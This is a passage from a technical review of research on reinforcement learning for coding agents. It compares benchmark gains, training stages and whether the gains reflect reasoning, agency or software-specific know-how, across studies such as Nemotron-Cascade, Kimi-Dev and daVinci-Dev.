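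A run at Xiaomi shows that an agent can improve on some of the same benchmarks without partial credit. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used a pass/fail reward on 5,545 tasks that they made by removing working features from open-source projects and asking the agent to rebuild them. Instead of using partial credit to reduce the number of useless groups, they dropped tasks that a strong model always or never solved and made 32 attempts at each remaining one. At a 10% success rate, making that many attempts cuts the share of useless groups from 43% to about 3%.

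### Gains on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks before and after training. The *DeepSWE* benchmark in the table is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tasks | Harness | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hard repairs across several files | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
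| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer tasks in seven fields | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
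| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, with up to 10 hours for each | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores went up, but half of the intervals extend below zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving four more tasks. The team's pooled estimate, which counts Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one benchmark, is firmer, with a gain of 7.0 points and an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The gain also appears on benchmarks released after the team collected its training tasks, so it can't simply be the result of training on those benchmarks.

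There is less evidence that the skill transfers to other harnesses. Four of the benchmarks ran in mini-swe-agent, a bare command-line loop that the training set-up imitated. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used unfamiliar harnesses. An outside evaluator measured the "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the team did not rerun that test, so differences in set-up could account for part of the 14.6-point gain. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks.

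### What the trained model did differently

To find out what had changed, Mehta's team first looked at the original model's failures on the DeepSWE benchmark. Most were near-misses. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing that already worked. The model generally knew how to build the feature but didn't quite finish it.

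The team then read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after. The original model's failures fell into four kinds.

Sometimes the original model lost track of a requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for a feature in a web framework, and the 18th was that two functions had to be methods of a particular object. The original model built nearly everything correctly but defined the functions outside the object. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that looked for the methods on the object. The trained model passed all 137.

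The original model also tested too narrowly. Another task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model's code handled only anonymous functions, but it passed all the model's own tests because they used only anonymous functions. The trained model started with the named-function example in the specification, then tried several other forms.

In other attempts, the original model broke something it was supposed to preserve. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing what visitors saw. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletion harmless in its final review. The trained model noted what had to remain before it edited anything.

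Finally, when a task came with nothing to check the answer against, the original model might test its work against its own assumptions, as it did on the two-dimensional physics problem described earlier. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check, which exposed an instability in its solver before it submitted. On a SWE-Marathon task that asked for a decompression program, the trained model had no compressed files to test with, so it first wrote a compressor to make some.

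The training reward should reinforce each of these habits. An agent loses part of the credit if it drops a requirement and all of it if it breaks a single test. It never sees a model answer or the tests for the requested feature, so it has to produce its own evidence that the work is right. Partly because the training tasks included no physics solvers or compressors, Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the domain knowledge it needed.

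The trained model also took fewer steps, with the median attempt falling from 150 to 98 on the DeepSWE benchmark and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. By contrast, DeepSWE-Preview and the agent trained by Golubev's team took more steps after training. Attempts by Ye and colleagues' agent grew from 37 turns to 50 on SWE-Bench Pro but shrank from 155 to 123 on a benchmark that requires writing whole programs. Longer attempts are therefore weak evidence that a model has become more agentic, since an agent may need more steps because it now checks its work, or fewer because it makes fewer mistakes.

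### How far the evidence supports "a way of finishing work"

The scores come from one training run and, for the trained model, one test run per benchmark. Surge AI sells training data and used its own tasks, so it has an interest in showing that a small expert-written set can improve a model substantially. It did not train the model on any other tasks for comparison.

A more serious problem is that the team only read pairs of attempts from tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved, so the trained model was bound to look better. Chance alone would produce some pairs like this. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the original model solved 30 tasks in a run by Surge AI and 35 in a run on the public leaderboard. Comparing attempts at the tasks that only the better run solved would probably also turn up a careless attempt next to a careful one, even though the model had no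 training between runs. The pairs illustrate what the change from training may consist of, but they can't show how common it is.

Ye and colleagues provide counts over many attempts, which are more reliable. Between early and late training, their agent went from 27 to 40 searches and file reads before its first edit, and from 2.0 to 2.5 different checks after its last one. Among attempts at the same task, the success rate was 4.2 points higher when the agent wrote and ran its own checks. This is only a correlation, but it comes from a different model, company and set of tasks, and it agrees with what Mehta's team describes. However, the share of the agent's code that it had drafted in its reasoning before writing it to a file also rose, from 36% to 63%, which supports the reasoning view.

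The tasks are also limited in range. Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 include science, hardware and media, but the agent still mostly writes code and runs commands. A habit of finishing software work might not extend to planning a conference. The same group has tested transfer more directly in the opposite direction, from office work to software.

Even if we accept the finding, careful checking of requirements could equally be called reasoning. A model that writes its whole answer in one turn can also forget the 18th requirement or rely on a false assumption. Mehta's team ran the model at maximum thinking effort throughout training, so the reward could have strengthened its thinking as easily as its behavior. A defender of the agency view would reply that the original model had read the requirement and understood the feature, but did not go back to the list before submitting. Mehta's team did not test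 this, but it could be settled by showing the original model its own unfinished code and asking, in a single turn, what was missing. If the model could spot the misplaced functions, its reasoning was good enough and the fault lay in how it managed the work.

### Better steps or better recovery

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether training mainly improves a model's judgement. The experiment put a model in the same situations before and after multi-turn training, sampled 16 possible next steps from each version, and scored them. If training had mainly improved judgement, the trained version should have chosen better steps in most situations. On an interactive coding task, it did so in only 46.8% of them, and its average step was no better.

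The trained version still completed more tasks because it recovered better from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the previous step, it chose the better next step 67.3% of the time. Continuing from those mistakes, it solved 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version. Its advantage also appeared late in an attempt rather than early. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if training improved agency, and it is hard to explain if training simply made the model reason better at every point.

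The gains also depended on having enough turns. With eight attempts per task and the full ten turns, the trained model solved 59.0% of the coding tasks at least once, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the untrained one (29.2% against 34.0%), apparently because it had learned to rely on being able to try again in later turns.

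This evidence is limited because the models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and ten turns is short compared with the attempts in the larger runs. The researchers also scored each coding step by how many tests its code passed, which undervalues a rough draft that the model submits early to see what fails. Finally, recovering from a mistake involves reading an error and working out its cause, which counts as diagnosis under the reasoning view.

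Zhu and colleagues also found that the model's reliance on retries could be avoided. They trained another copy with a limit on turns that varied from task to task, and told it how many it had left. The quality of its individual steps no longer declined during training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 38.1% of the coding tasks, more than the untrained model did, and with all of them it solved 61.2%. Both copies trained in the act-and-observe format with the same kind of reward, but only the one with the varying limit also learned to make better use of its early turns.

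## The case that it mostly teaches software work

Someone who has fixed a few hundred bugs knows things that careful thought and persistence don't provide. They know that shared functions tend to have callers in unexpected places, that existing tests rarely cover the behaviour described in a bug report, and that a three-line patch is usually safer than a thirty-line one. On the calendar bug, they would check what else uses the meeting function before changing it, more or less out of habit. Perhaps coding RL mainly gives models this kind of trade knowledge, and calling it "reasoning" or "agency" overstates what they learn.

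If reinforcement learning on coding tasks mostly teaches software work, training on repositories should raise scores on repository tasks but not on maths or science, and training on maths or contest puzzles should do little for repository repair. This would also support the criticism that developers train on the kinds of task used to measure time horizons. Testing it requires scores on many benchmarks from just before and just after the software training, which developers can't provide if they mix several kinds of training together.

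### Nemotron-Cascade, one stage at a time

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports the scores of three NVIDIA models after each stage of their training. Two of the models have 8 billion parameters and the third has 14 billion. One of the smaller models can answer with or without written thinking, and the other two always write out their thinking. All three learned from worked examples and then went through five rounds of reinforcement learning in the same order. The first round was preference training, with rewards from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. The next four were instruction-following, maths, contest coding and, last, the repair of real repositories.

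The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved in a pipeline after each stage, averaged over four runs, and the change in percentage points.

| After this stage | 8B, always thinks | 8B, thinking optional | 14B, always thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 30.2 | 26.1 | 34.5 |
| Preference training | 33.3 (+3.1) | 28.2 (+2.1) | 38.8 (+4.3) |
| Instruction-following | 32.4 (−0.9) | 28.3 (+0.1) | 38.4 (−0.4) |
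| Maths | 32.5 (+0.1) | 30.6 (+2.3) | 39.7 (+1.3) |
| Contest coding | 33.3 (+0.8) | 31.6 (+1.0) | 39.6 (−0.1) |
| Repository repair | 38.5 (+5.2) | 37.2 (+5.6) | 43.1 (+3.5) |

The repair stage gave both 8B models their largest gain. Maths and contest coding, which are closest to pure reasoning, together added 0.9, 3.3 and 1.2 points. The contest coding result is the hardest to explain if the training mostly teaches reasoning. That stage raised scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of difficult, self-contained contest problems, by 2.4 to 4.1 points, but changed scores on SWE-bench, which tests fixing bugs in large projects, by at most a point.

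The repair stage did just as little for the models' other abilities. On seven tests of knowledge, maths and contest coding, the three models' scores changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 points, and 13 of the 21 scores fell. All three models scored slightly lower on GPQA's science questions. NVIDIA's developers attribute these changes mostly to ordinary variation between test runs and between saved versions of a model.

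Preference training is a partial exception. It gave the 14B model 4.3 points, more than the repair stage did, although the developers say its prompts contained no maths or code. They credit it with making answers less wordy and repetitive, which helps a model finish within a length limit. A SWE-bench score evidently depends partly on habits unrelated to software. The table therefore supports the limited claim that training on software mostly improved performance on software tasks.

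### What the repair stage taught

The repair stage used single-turn patch tasks, often with irrelevant files in the prompt, and never ran the code. A patch identical to the developer's earned 1, leaving the code unchanged earned 0, and a patch that the software couldn't parse earned −1. Any other patch earned another model's estimate of the probability that it meant the same thing as the developer's.

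In a side experiment, the developers trained an earlier version of the 14B model on repairs and tested it under two conditions. When the prompt contained only the right files, training raised its score from 41.7% to 43.0%. When it contained the top four files from a search, the score rose from 38.8% to 42.3%. The gap between the two conditions therefore shrank from 2.9 points to 0.7. In runs with other prompt lengths it shrank less, to between 1.3 and 2.4 points. Part of the gain with search results, and most of it in the first run, thus seems to have come from coping with imperfect search results rather than from writing better repairs.

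The developers had designed the stage with this in mind. In the worked examples, the model had seen only files that needed changing, whereas the benchmark pipeline supplies whatever files its search returns. Learning to ignore irrelevant code is useful in real projects, but here it also trained the model for the benchmark's conditions.

The same experiment suggests that the gain from repair didn't depend on the maths and contest coding that came before it in the main run. The earlier version of the 14B model had trained on neither, and it still gained 3.5 points, the same as the final model. It ended within a point of the final model's 43.1%, although it made only eight attempts per task in training, compared with 16 in the main run.

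### A weaker starting model

Wei and colleagues also used single-turn repair and a similarity reward, but they reported gains on tasks well outside repositories. The starting models may explain the difference. Wei's team started from Llama-3.3-70B, which was not a reasoning model and, as described earlier, had a lot of formatting to learn. NVIDIA's models had already learned from millions of long worked solutions in maths, science and programming, and from 127,000 worked repairs. By the time the 14B model reached the repair stage, it could solve 90% of the 2024 AIME.

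If a model's first round of reinforcement learning mostly teaches it to think at length and present its answer properly, Llama could have learned this from bug fixes or almost any other task with a checkable answer. NVIDIA's models had already learned these skills. Similarly, the maths stage of their training improved coding less than it had in the developers' previous work, which the developers attribute largely to starting with models that could already reason well.

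This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A ceiling on the tests can't fully explain the lack of wider gains, because the 14B model still missed about 30% of the GPQA questions and a quarter of the contest problems. The two results also conflict less than they appear to. SWE-RL's best-supported gains outside repair were in tracing what short programs do, and *Nemotron-Cascade* includes no test of that skill. Other researchers could run one, since NVIDIA released the saved 8B model from each stage, and *Coopshift* (2026) has already used these models to study cooperation. A better experiment would train one copy of a weak model on maths and another on bug fixes, for the same number of steps, and compare the two.

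The models in these experiments were small, and none used a terminal during the repair stage. The results can't show whether agents, too, learn mostly software work.

### How narrow are an agent's lessons?

For agents, the most direct evidence of narrow learning comes from imitation. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on other models' successful attempts at various tasks. After the 32-billion-parameter model trained on bug fixes from the SWE-Gym collection, its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. But its score on a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs fell from 9.0% to 2.8%. A second collection of bug fixes had a similar effect, but a third, SWE-smith, improved both skills.

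Reinforcement learning may cause less of this damage. NVIDIA's developers argue that a model trained on its own attempts keeps using its old skills where they still earn rewards, while a model trained to copy examples can drift away from anything the examples leave out. The other scores did hold steady during their repair stage.

Xie and colleagues also tested which parts of a training task matter. In one task, the agent only had to find the function that matched a description and write a comment in it. After training on 500 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 1.8%. That was slightly more than the 10.6% it solved after training on 491 actual bug fixes. The model evidently lacked practice at searching a project and editing the right file. When the task had the agent write its plan in a message instead of in the file, most of the benefit disappeared.

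Contest problems transferred poorly here as well. The researchers put them inside a dummy repository so that the agent used the same tools as on a real project, but training on them improved bug fixing less than training on writing documentation in real repositories did. This agrees with the result of NVIDIA's contest coding stage, though the training method was different.

Training the agents on the same 12 projects that SWE-bench uses gave no extra benefit, while spreading the same number of examples over 500 projects did help. The agents were therefore not learning facts about particular projects. The result fits with their learning general knowledge of software work, which carries over from one project to another.

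### A software-only run on a stronger model

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a much stronger NVIDIA model by reinforcement learning on repository tasks alone. This was also a Surge AI run, but it used all-or-nothing scoring.

The kind of thing the model learned shows in a task to make a web chat program read a login setting under its official name. The original model looked the setting up through a constant that had the right label but, in that version of the software, still held an older, provisional name. It ran the existing tests, which didn't cover the new setting, and declared the change verified. The trained model made the same mistake at first, but then wrote a temporary test, saw it fail, read the code that defined the constant and corrected the lookup. The original model lacked the programmer's habit of not relying on old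 tests to check new behaviour, and the task required no difficult logic or planning. On the benchmark this task came from, the model wrote its own test or scratch file in 14.3% of attempts before training and 32.6% after.

The gains depended heavily on the conditions of the test.

| Test | Conditions | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Harness used in training | 86.9% | 92.1% | 3.3 to 7.1 |
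| SWE-bench Verified | Same harness | 73.3% | 72.8% | −2.7 to 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Harness used in training | 63.9% | 70.3% | 2.4 to 10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A different harness | 65.8% | 67.4% | −2.2 to 5.4 |
| Repositories kept out of training | Medium thinking effort, as in training | 31.1% | 39.7% | 6.4 to 10.8 |
| Repositories kept out of training | Full thinking effort | 35.4% | 37.8% | −0.2 to 5.1 |

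On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, most of the gain disappeared in an unfamiliar harness, although the two intervals overlap and the true difference could be small. Thinking effort made a clearer difference. On unfamiliar repositories, the model gained 8.6 points at medium effort, the level it had trained with, but only 2.4 at full effort. What it learned may be specific to the training set-up. Training may also have given the model at medium effort some of what the original model got from thinking for longer. Full effort raised the original model's score by about four points but did not improve the trained model's.

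The flat score on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment that looked for signs, before models had opened the project, that they had memorized this benchmark's tasks. Every model tested showed clear signs on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could reproduce parts of the actual patch or tests. A model that has partly memorized a fix has less to gain from better checking. Memorization is less of a concern for the gains in NVIDIA's repair stage, since the developers removed all the benchmark's projects from the training data.

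The same work also includes evidence against a purely software-based explanation. Mehta and Chen trained four other copies of the model, one each on office tools, charts, documents and complicated written instructions. Each copy got better at gathering or checking what its task depended on. The copy trained on charts, for instance, began to measure the marks with code instead of judging them by eye. If such different material produces much the same change, the test-writing habit may be a general lesson applied to software.

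### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and a label that moved

In March 2026, NVIDIA released a successor model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. The final stage described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* is still software work. It keeps the single-turn repair and adds multi-turn tasks in OpenHands, a widely used agent harness. The model makes 64 attempts at each multi-turn task, and the reward comes from running the code.

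The developers don't compare the two parts, though a comparison would be very useful. They report scores before and after single-turn repair but none for the multi-turn part alone. The released model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, compared with 50.8% after single-turn repair. These scores show no visible gain from the multi-turn training, but they may not come from the same sequence of saved models. The first report was so informative because it gave the full set of scores after each stage, which the developers don't do here.

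The released model's results do show that a model can excel in contests and still lag at software work. It reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, and it solved 87.2% of LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 74.6% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model of similar size. On SWE-bench Verified, however, it solved 50.2%, compared with 69.2% for the Alibaba model. NVIDIA's developers conclude that they need more agentic reinforcement learning and an initial training richer in knowledge. The two models were initially trained on different text, so the gap can't be entirely due to reinforcement learning.

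NVIDIA described the software stage differently in its two reports. In the first, the developers chose to train code repair because it was the step in their three-step pipeline "requiring the highest level of reasoning", and they listed SWE-bench Verified among the coding tests. In the second, they described the stage as being for "mastering agentic software interactions" and listed SWE-bench Verified under "Agentic". The new multi-turn part justifies some of this change. But the single-turn repair exercise remains largely unchanged, and within four months NVIDIA went from describing it as reasoning practice to including it in an agentic stage.

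Later NVIDIA models moved further towards the multi-turn format. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the software specialist that helped train that model trained first on single-step tasks, which the developers also call "agentic", and then, in its last stage, on multi-turn work in repositories. The report's subtitle describes the finished model as one for "Agentic Reasoning".

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives a practical reason for training on software tasks in a separate stage. Attempts at these tasks are slow and long, and would hold up the shorter tasks if the model trained on both together. The separate stage is therefore weak evidence that software is a separate skill.

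## The case that the two are stages of one skill

NVIDIA put single-turn repair and multi-turn work in the same training stage without explaining how one might help the other. Yang and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in their September 2025 report on Kimi-Dev. They argue that single-turn training builds the separate abilities an agent needs, such as finding the faulty file, repairing it and checking the repair. A little agentic training then teaches the model how to use the commands, what to do next and when to go back to an earlier step, so that it can combine these abilities. On this view, reasoning training and agentic training on code are earlier and later stages of learning one skill.

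The team also had practical reasons to begin with single turns. Multi-turn reinforcement learning often becomes unstable or collapses once attempts run past a few dozen steps. Recorded agent attempts are expensive because someone has to build a working copy of each project and pay to run a strong model in it. Even an automated process built working copies for only 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks in one collection.

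### Training the separate abilities

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an Alibaba model that had learned only to continue text. They trained it in three steps:

1. **Mid-training.** The model continued to learn by predicting text, but now the text was about 150 billion tokens of software data. Much of it consisted of real code changes from GitHub, rewritten as the questions and answers of an agentless pipeline.
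2. **Worked examples of long reasoning.** DeepSeek-R1 played the BugFixer and the TestWriter, and the model learned to imitate its written thinking.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised writing patches and tests, with ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems per round. The team set aside problems that the model had failed 16 times out of 16, then brought them back as it improved. As its scores rose, its answers grew longer and contained more analysis and self-checking.

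The finished pipeline scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified by writing 40 patches and 40 tests for each bug and picking the best patch. With one patch and one test, it scored 48.0%, about the same as the agent version's 48.6% at a single attempt.

### What it cost to make an agent

To turn the finished Kimi-Dev (the RL model) into an agent, the team fine-tuned it on up to 5,016 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fix artificial bugs, taken from the SWE-smith collection. They did the same with three earlier versions: the base model, the mid-trained model and the reasoning model (saved after training on the DeepSeek-R1 examples).

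The base model needed all 5,016 attempts, about 400 million tokens, to reach its best score. The RL model matched that score after 100 attempts, or about 8 million tokens. In the powers of two that the team uses, the ratio is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^{5} = 48$$

This 48-fold saving applies only to the agent examples. Mid-training alone used about 370 times as many tokens as all the agent attempts, so total training increased. This can still be worthwhile for a developer, because text from GitHub is plentiful and recorded agent attempts are scarce. But anyone who obtains the finished model can also turn it into a working agent with relatively few agent examples, which is a problem for proposals to withhold agency.

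Most of the head start seems to have come from mid-training. The mid-trained model did worse than the reasoning and RL models when it had seen almost no agent examples, but it caught up after 200. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which presents a rival recipe, gives scores for the full set of attempts. It reports 38.0% for the base model, from its own fine-tuning run, and about 46% for the mid-trained model, estimated from a graph. The RL model scored 48.6%. If those figures are comparable, the model gained about eight of the roughly ten points before any reinforcement learning.

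Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model slightly worse at acting as an agent at first. When the team ran the models as agents without any agent examples, the RL model did worse than the reasoning model. They suspect it had become too used to the pipeline's question-and-answer format. A single training update on agent examples brought the two roughly level, so reinforcement learning does not seem to have made the model harder to teach. Still, the initial result is odd if each stage is supposed to bring the model closer to being an agent.

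With 200 agent examples, the reasoning model's score dropped sharply before recovering, while the RL model's did not. The team suggests that the reasoning model memorized a narrow set of examples and the RL model had skills that transferred better. The drop could also be a fluke, since one point on a curve is weak evidence for either claim.

### Longer attempts

Yang and colleagues also suspected that a model that has learned to question and revise its work within one long answer would make better use of a long series of turns. They tested this by fine-tuning all four versions on the full set of agent attempts and varying how many turns each could take. They counted a bug as solved if any of three attempts fixed it. The base model stopped gaining much after about 50 turns, the mid-trained model after about 60 and the reasoning model after about 70, while the RL model was still improving beyond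 70.

This is some of the best evidence for the stage view, because none of the four had any multi-turn reinforcement learning. Multi-turn training improved a model's performance late in an attempt in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and practice at single answers seems to have done something similar here. But part of the improvement, from 50 turns to 60, came with mid-training, before the model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. With more knowledge of code, a model may simply have more useful things left to try at turn 60.

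### Better first patches or better recoveries

The agent's instructions suggest five steps: read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the script again, and consider unusual cases. The team had another model, Kimi K2, label each turn with its step. They then checked whether the code was already correct after the agent finished its first edit and before it reran the script. Each version attempted each of the 500 bugs three times, for a total of 1,500 attempts.

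| | Base model | RL model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the first edit | 484 | 605 | +121 |
| Added by the end of the attempt | 94 | 113 | +19 |
| Solved in total | 578 | 718 | +140 |

In 121 (86%) of the RL model's 140 extra successes, the agent already had a working patch before it reran its tests. This appears to be what the stage view predicts: single-turn training gave the model practice at writing patches, and its gains as an agent came mostly from writing better ones.

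The split is less favourable to single-turn skill than it looks. By the end of its first edit, the agent has usually searched the project, opened files and run its script once. A better first patch could come from a better search, which is part of acting, or from better reasoning about the results. The table separates work done before the rerun from work done after it, and both involve reasoning and acting.

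The second reason is that the RL model had fewer failures left to recover from. The base model's first patch was wrong in 1,016 attempts, and its later steps added successes equal to 9.3% of that number. The RL model's first patch was wrong in 895 attempts, and its later steps added successes equal to 12.6% of those. The RL model's recovery rate was about a third higher, on bugs that were probably harder on average, so the 19 extra recoveries understate how much it had improved at recovering from a wrong first patch.

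The team uses the later gains to measure "reflection", but it notes that those gains also depend on the tests the agent writes along the way. It therefore calls the analysis coarse-grained and leaves a separate measurement of test-writing to future work.

One recovery involved a bug in SymPy, a Python maths library. A Python class can declare a fixed list of attributes to save memory, but the saving is lost if any of its parent classes lacks such a declaration. The person who reported the bug wrote that SymPy's symbols had lost this saving, and guessed that "some parent class" was responsible. Kimi-Dev never found the right file in its 40 attempts as a pipeline, and in most of them it edited the file where symbols are defined.

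As agents, all four versions reproduced the bug easily but got the first patch wrong. Three then switched between the wrong files. The RL model wrote a short program that listed every parent class and showed which one lacked the declaration, then fixed that class. The team chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen. But it fits the idea that both kinds of training matter, because the pipeline could not have run that program, and the three weaker agents could have but did not.

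### Agent practice in the mid-training

The stage view depends on the earlier training being non-agentic, but Kimi-Dev's was partly agentic. Its mid-training data included about 10 billion tokens from simulated agent sessions. The model was trained on these four times, so they made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens.

In these sessions, a model opened files and searched a project with simulated tools that couldn't run code. The team inserted steps in which the agent opened a file, found that it needed no changes and moved on. They also rewrote developers' real changes as a series of actions, using each developer's note as the agent's reasoning and adding a "stop" command at the end. Another 20 billion tokens presented real changes in the order developers made them. The team says this format "closely parallels" the way an agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

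So the mid-trained model had already practised the act-and-observe format, though without seeing the result of running its code. Only the DeepSeek-R1 examples and the reinforcement learning were single-turn throughout, and they contributed the smaller part of the head start. The experiment can't show how far a purely single-turn start would have taken the model, because the team didn't repeat the mid-training without the simulated sessions.

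Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) have since run a similar comparison on one of the company's own models in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They used 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, including code changes, whole repositories and build logs. One of two versions of the data also contained a small share of recorded agent attempts. The models trained on these two versions, and a third without mid-training, then went through the same long fine-tuning on agent examples.

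| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified, usual harness | Average over six harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| Software data only | 60.5% | 49.9% |
| Software data and agent attempts | 63.5% | 59.8% |

Software data alone added less than a point in the usual harness, and most of the gain came from the agent attempts. Each result comes from a single run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise. The ten-point difference across harnesses is too large to dismiss as noise, so the simulated sessions, rather than the pipeline exercises, may have produced much of the benefit of Kimi-Dev's mid-training.

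The comparison is not a direct test of Kimi-Dev. NVIDIA's software data had no equivalent of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning examples or the single-turn reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning was also about 250 times longer than Kimi-Dev's, so the model had less need for a head start.

### daVinci-Dev and the objection to separate exercises

*daVinci-Dev* argues against teaching the steps of a repair separately. A finished code change shows which files the developer edited, but not how the developer found those files, what they read first or how test results changed their mind. A model that learns to find files in one exercise and edit them in another still has to learn how each step leads to the next.

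Their alternative uses two kinds of data. Most of the data, 68.6 billion tokens, comes from pull requests, with each example keeping the bug report, the full text of the relevant files and the sequence of edits together. The rest is about 74,000 recorded attempts by another model, GLM-4.6, in working copies of real projects. Three-quarters of these attempts failed, and they kept the failures so that the model would see realistic debugging. The developers used the same base model as Kimi-Dev and a similar agent harness.

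They then fine-tuned each model on one of two sets of agent attempts. The first was SWE-smith, which Yang's team had used. The second was much stronger and contained about 18,500 successful attempts by GLM-4.6 on real projects. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

| Training before the agent examples | After SWE-smith attempts | After GLM-4.6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.0% | 56.6% |
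| Kimi-Dev, mid-training only | about 46.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-Dev, all three steps | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| daVinci-Dev, pull requests only | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| daVinci-Dev, pull requests and agent attempts | not tested | 58.5% |

The abstract of *daVinci-Dev* claims that the model outperforms Kimi-Dev in both settings with less than half the mid-training. This overstates the results with the SWE-smith attempts, where the new recipe ties with Kimi-Dev's mid-training, whose score is an estimate, and scores below the complete Kimi-Dev. Singhal and colleagues say more cautiously that the recipe matches Kimi-Dev with fewer than half the tokens. With the better attempts, daVinci-Dev leads by about two points, but this comparison is also imperfect. Moonshot AI had not released the mid-trained Kimi-Dev, so daVinci-Dev's developers had to start from the finished model. This may have lowered Kimi-Dev's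 score if reinforcement learning had tied it too closely to the pipeline's format.

The base model's scores are a bigger problem for the stage view. After fine-tuning on the better agent examples, the base model scored 56.6% and Kimi-Dev 56.2%, so Kimi-Dev's earlier training brought no visible benefit. Better examples alone had raised the base model's score by 18.6 points, more than any earlier training did in either recipe. daVinci-Dev's mid-training added less than two points once the examples were good, and the Python portion of its pull requests, used alone, added nothing (56.5%). Single-turn training therefore seems to be a useful substitute for agent examples when those are scarce or weak, but not a necessary first stage.

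daVinci-Dev's lead does not prove that a model has to learn by acting, because the pull-request examples contain no actions with real results. daVinci-Dev worked out which files were relevant from the finished change, and it concedes that this data has the structure of an agent's work but lacks the feedback. At most, the result suggests that a model learns more when the steps of a repair are kept together.

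One of their comparisons even supports a version of the stage view. After mid-training on the agent attempts alone, the model solved 47.1% of the bugs with no further fine-tuning. Adding 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%. The developers conclude that a model learns how to interact with a project from the attempts, and gains knowledge and exposure to a wide variety of code changes from the pull requests. The larger run used about ten times as much data, so we can't credit the whole gain to combining the two.

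### How general the shared skill is

If the stages build one skill, it may be fairly narrow. Yang and colleagues tested their four versions on two further sets of 300 bugs, one of recent bugs and the other covering nine programming languages. With few agent examples, the reasoning and RL models did better than the base model. With more examples, the base and mid-trained models nearly caught up. The code changes in Kimi-Dev's mid-training were all in Python, which may partly explain the results on the nine-language set.

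*daVinci-Dev* shows a similar pattern. Mid-training on Python pull requests and agent attempts raised scores on three coding tests by 3 to 23 points, but on three science tests by only 0.4 to 2.1 points. *daVinci-Dev* interprets the science gains as a sign that software work builds general reasoning. The difference in size between the coding and science gains fits better with the idea that both stages draw mainly on knowledge of software.

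The stages also don't have to come in Kimi-Dev's order. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* had already been trained to imitate recorded agent attempts when single-turn repair training slightly raised its score as an agent. If that gain is real, single-turn practice can improve an existing agent as well as prepare a model to become one.

Kimi-Dev's agentic stage consisted only of imitation. The team expects a single-turn start to make agentic training more stable and efficient, but it did not go on to multi-turn reinforcement learning, where the instability arises. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some evidence of how earlier training affects that stage. A model that first imitated 60 demonstrations reached 85% success after 400 practice episodes, while a model without demonstrations needed 5,000 episodes to reach 88%. But when the starting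 model had been trained in a different domain, training quickly collapsed, probably because the behavior it had learned didn't suit the new environment. Single-turn repair shares its subject matter with agentic coding but has a different format, so it could help or hinder multi-turn reinforcement learning.

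## Whether the learned skill carries over between coding and other work

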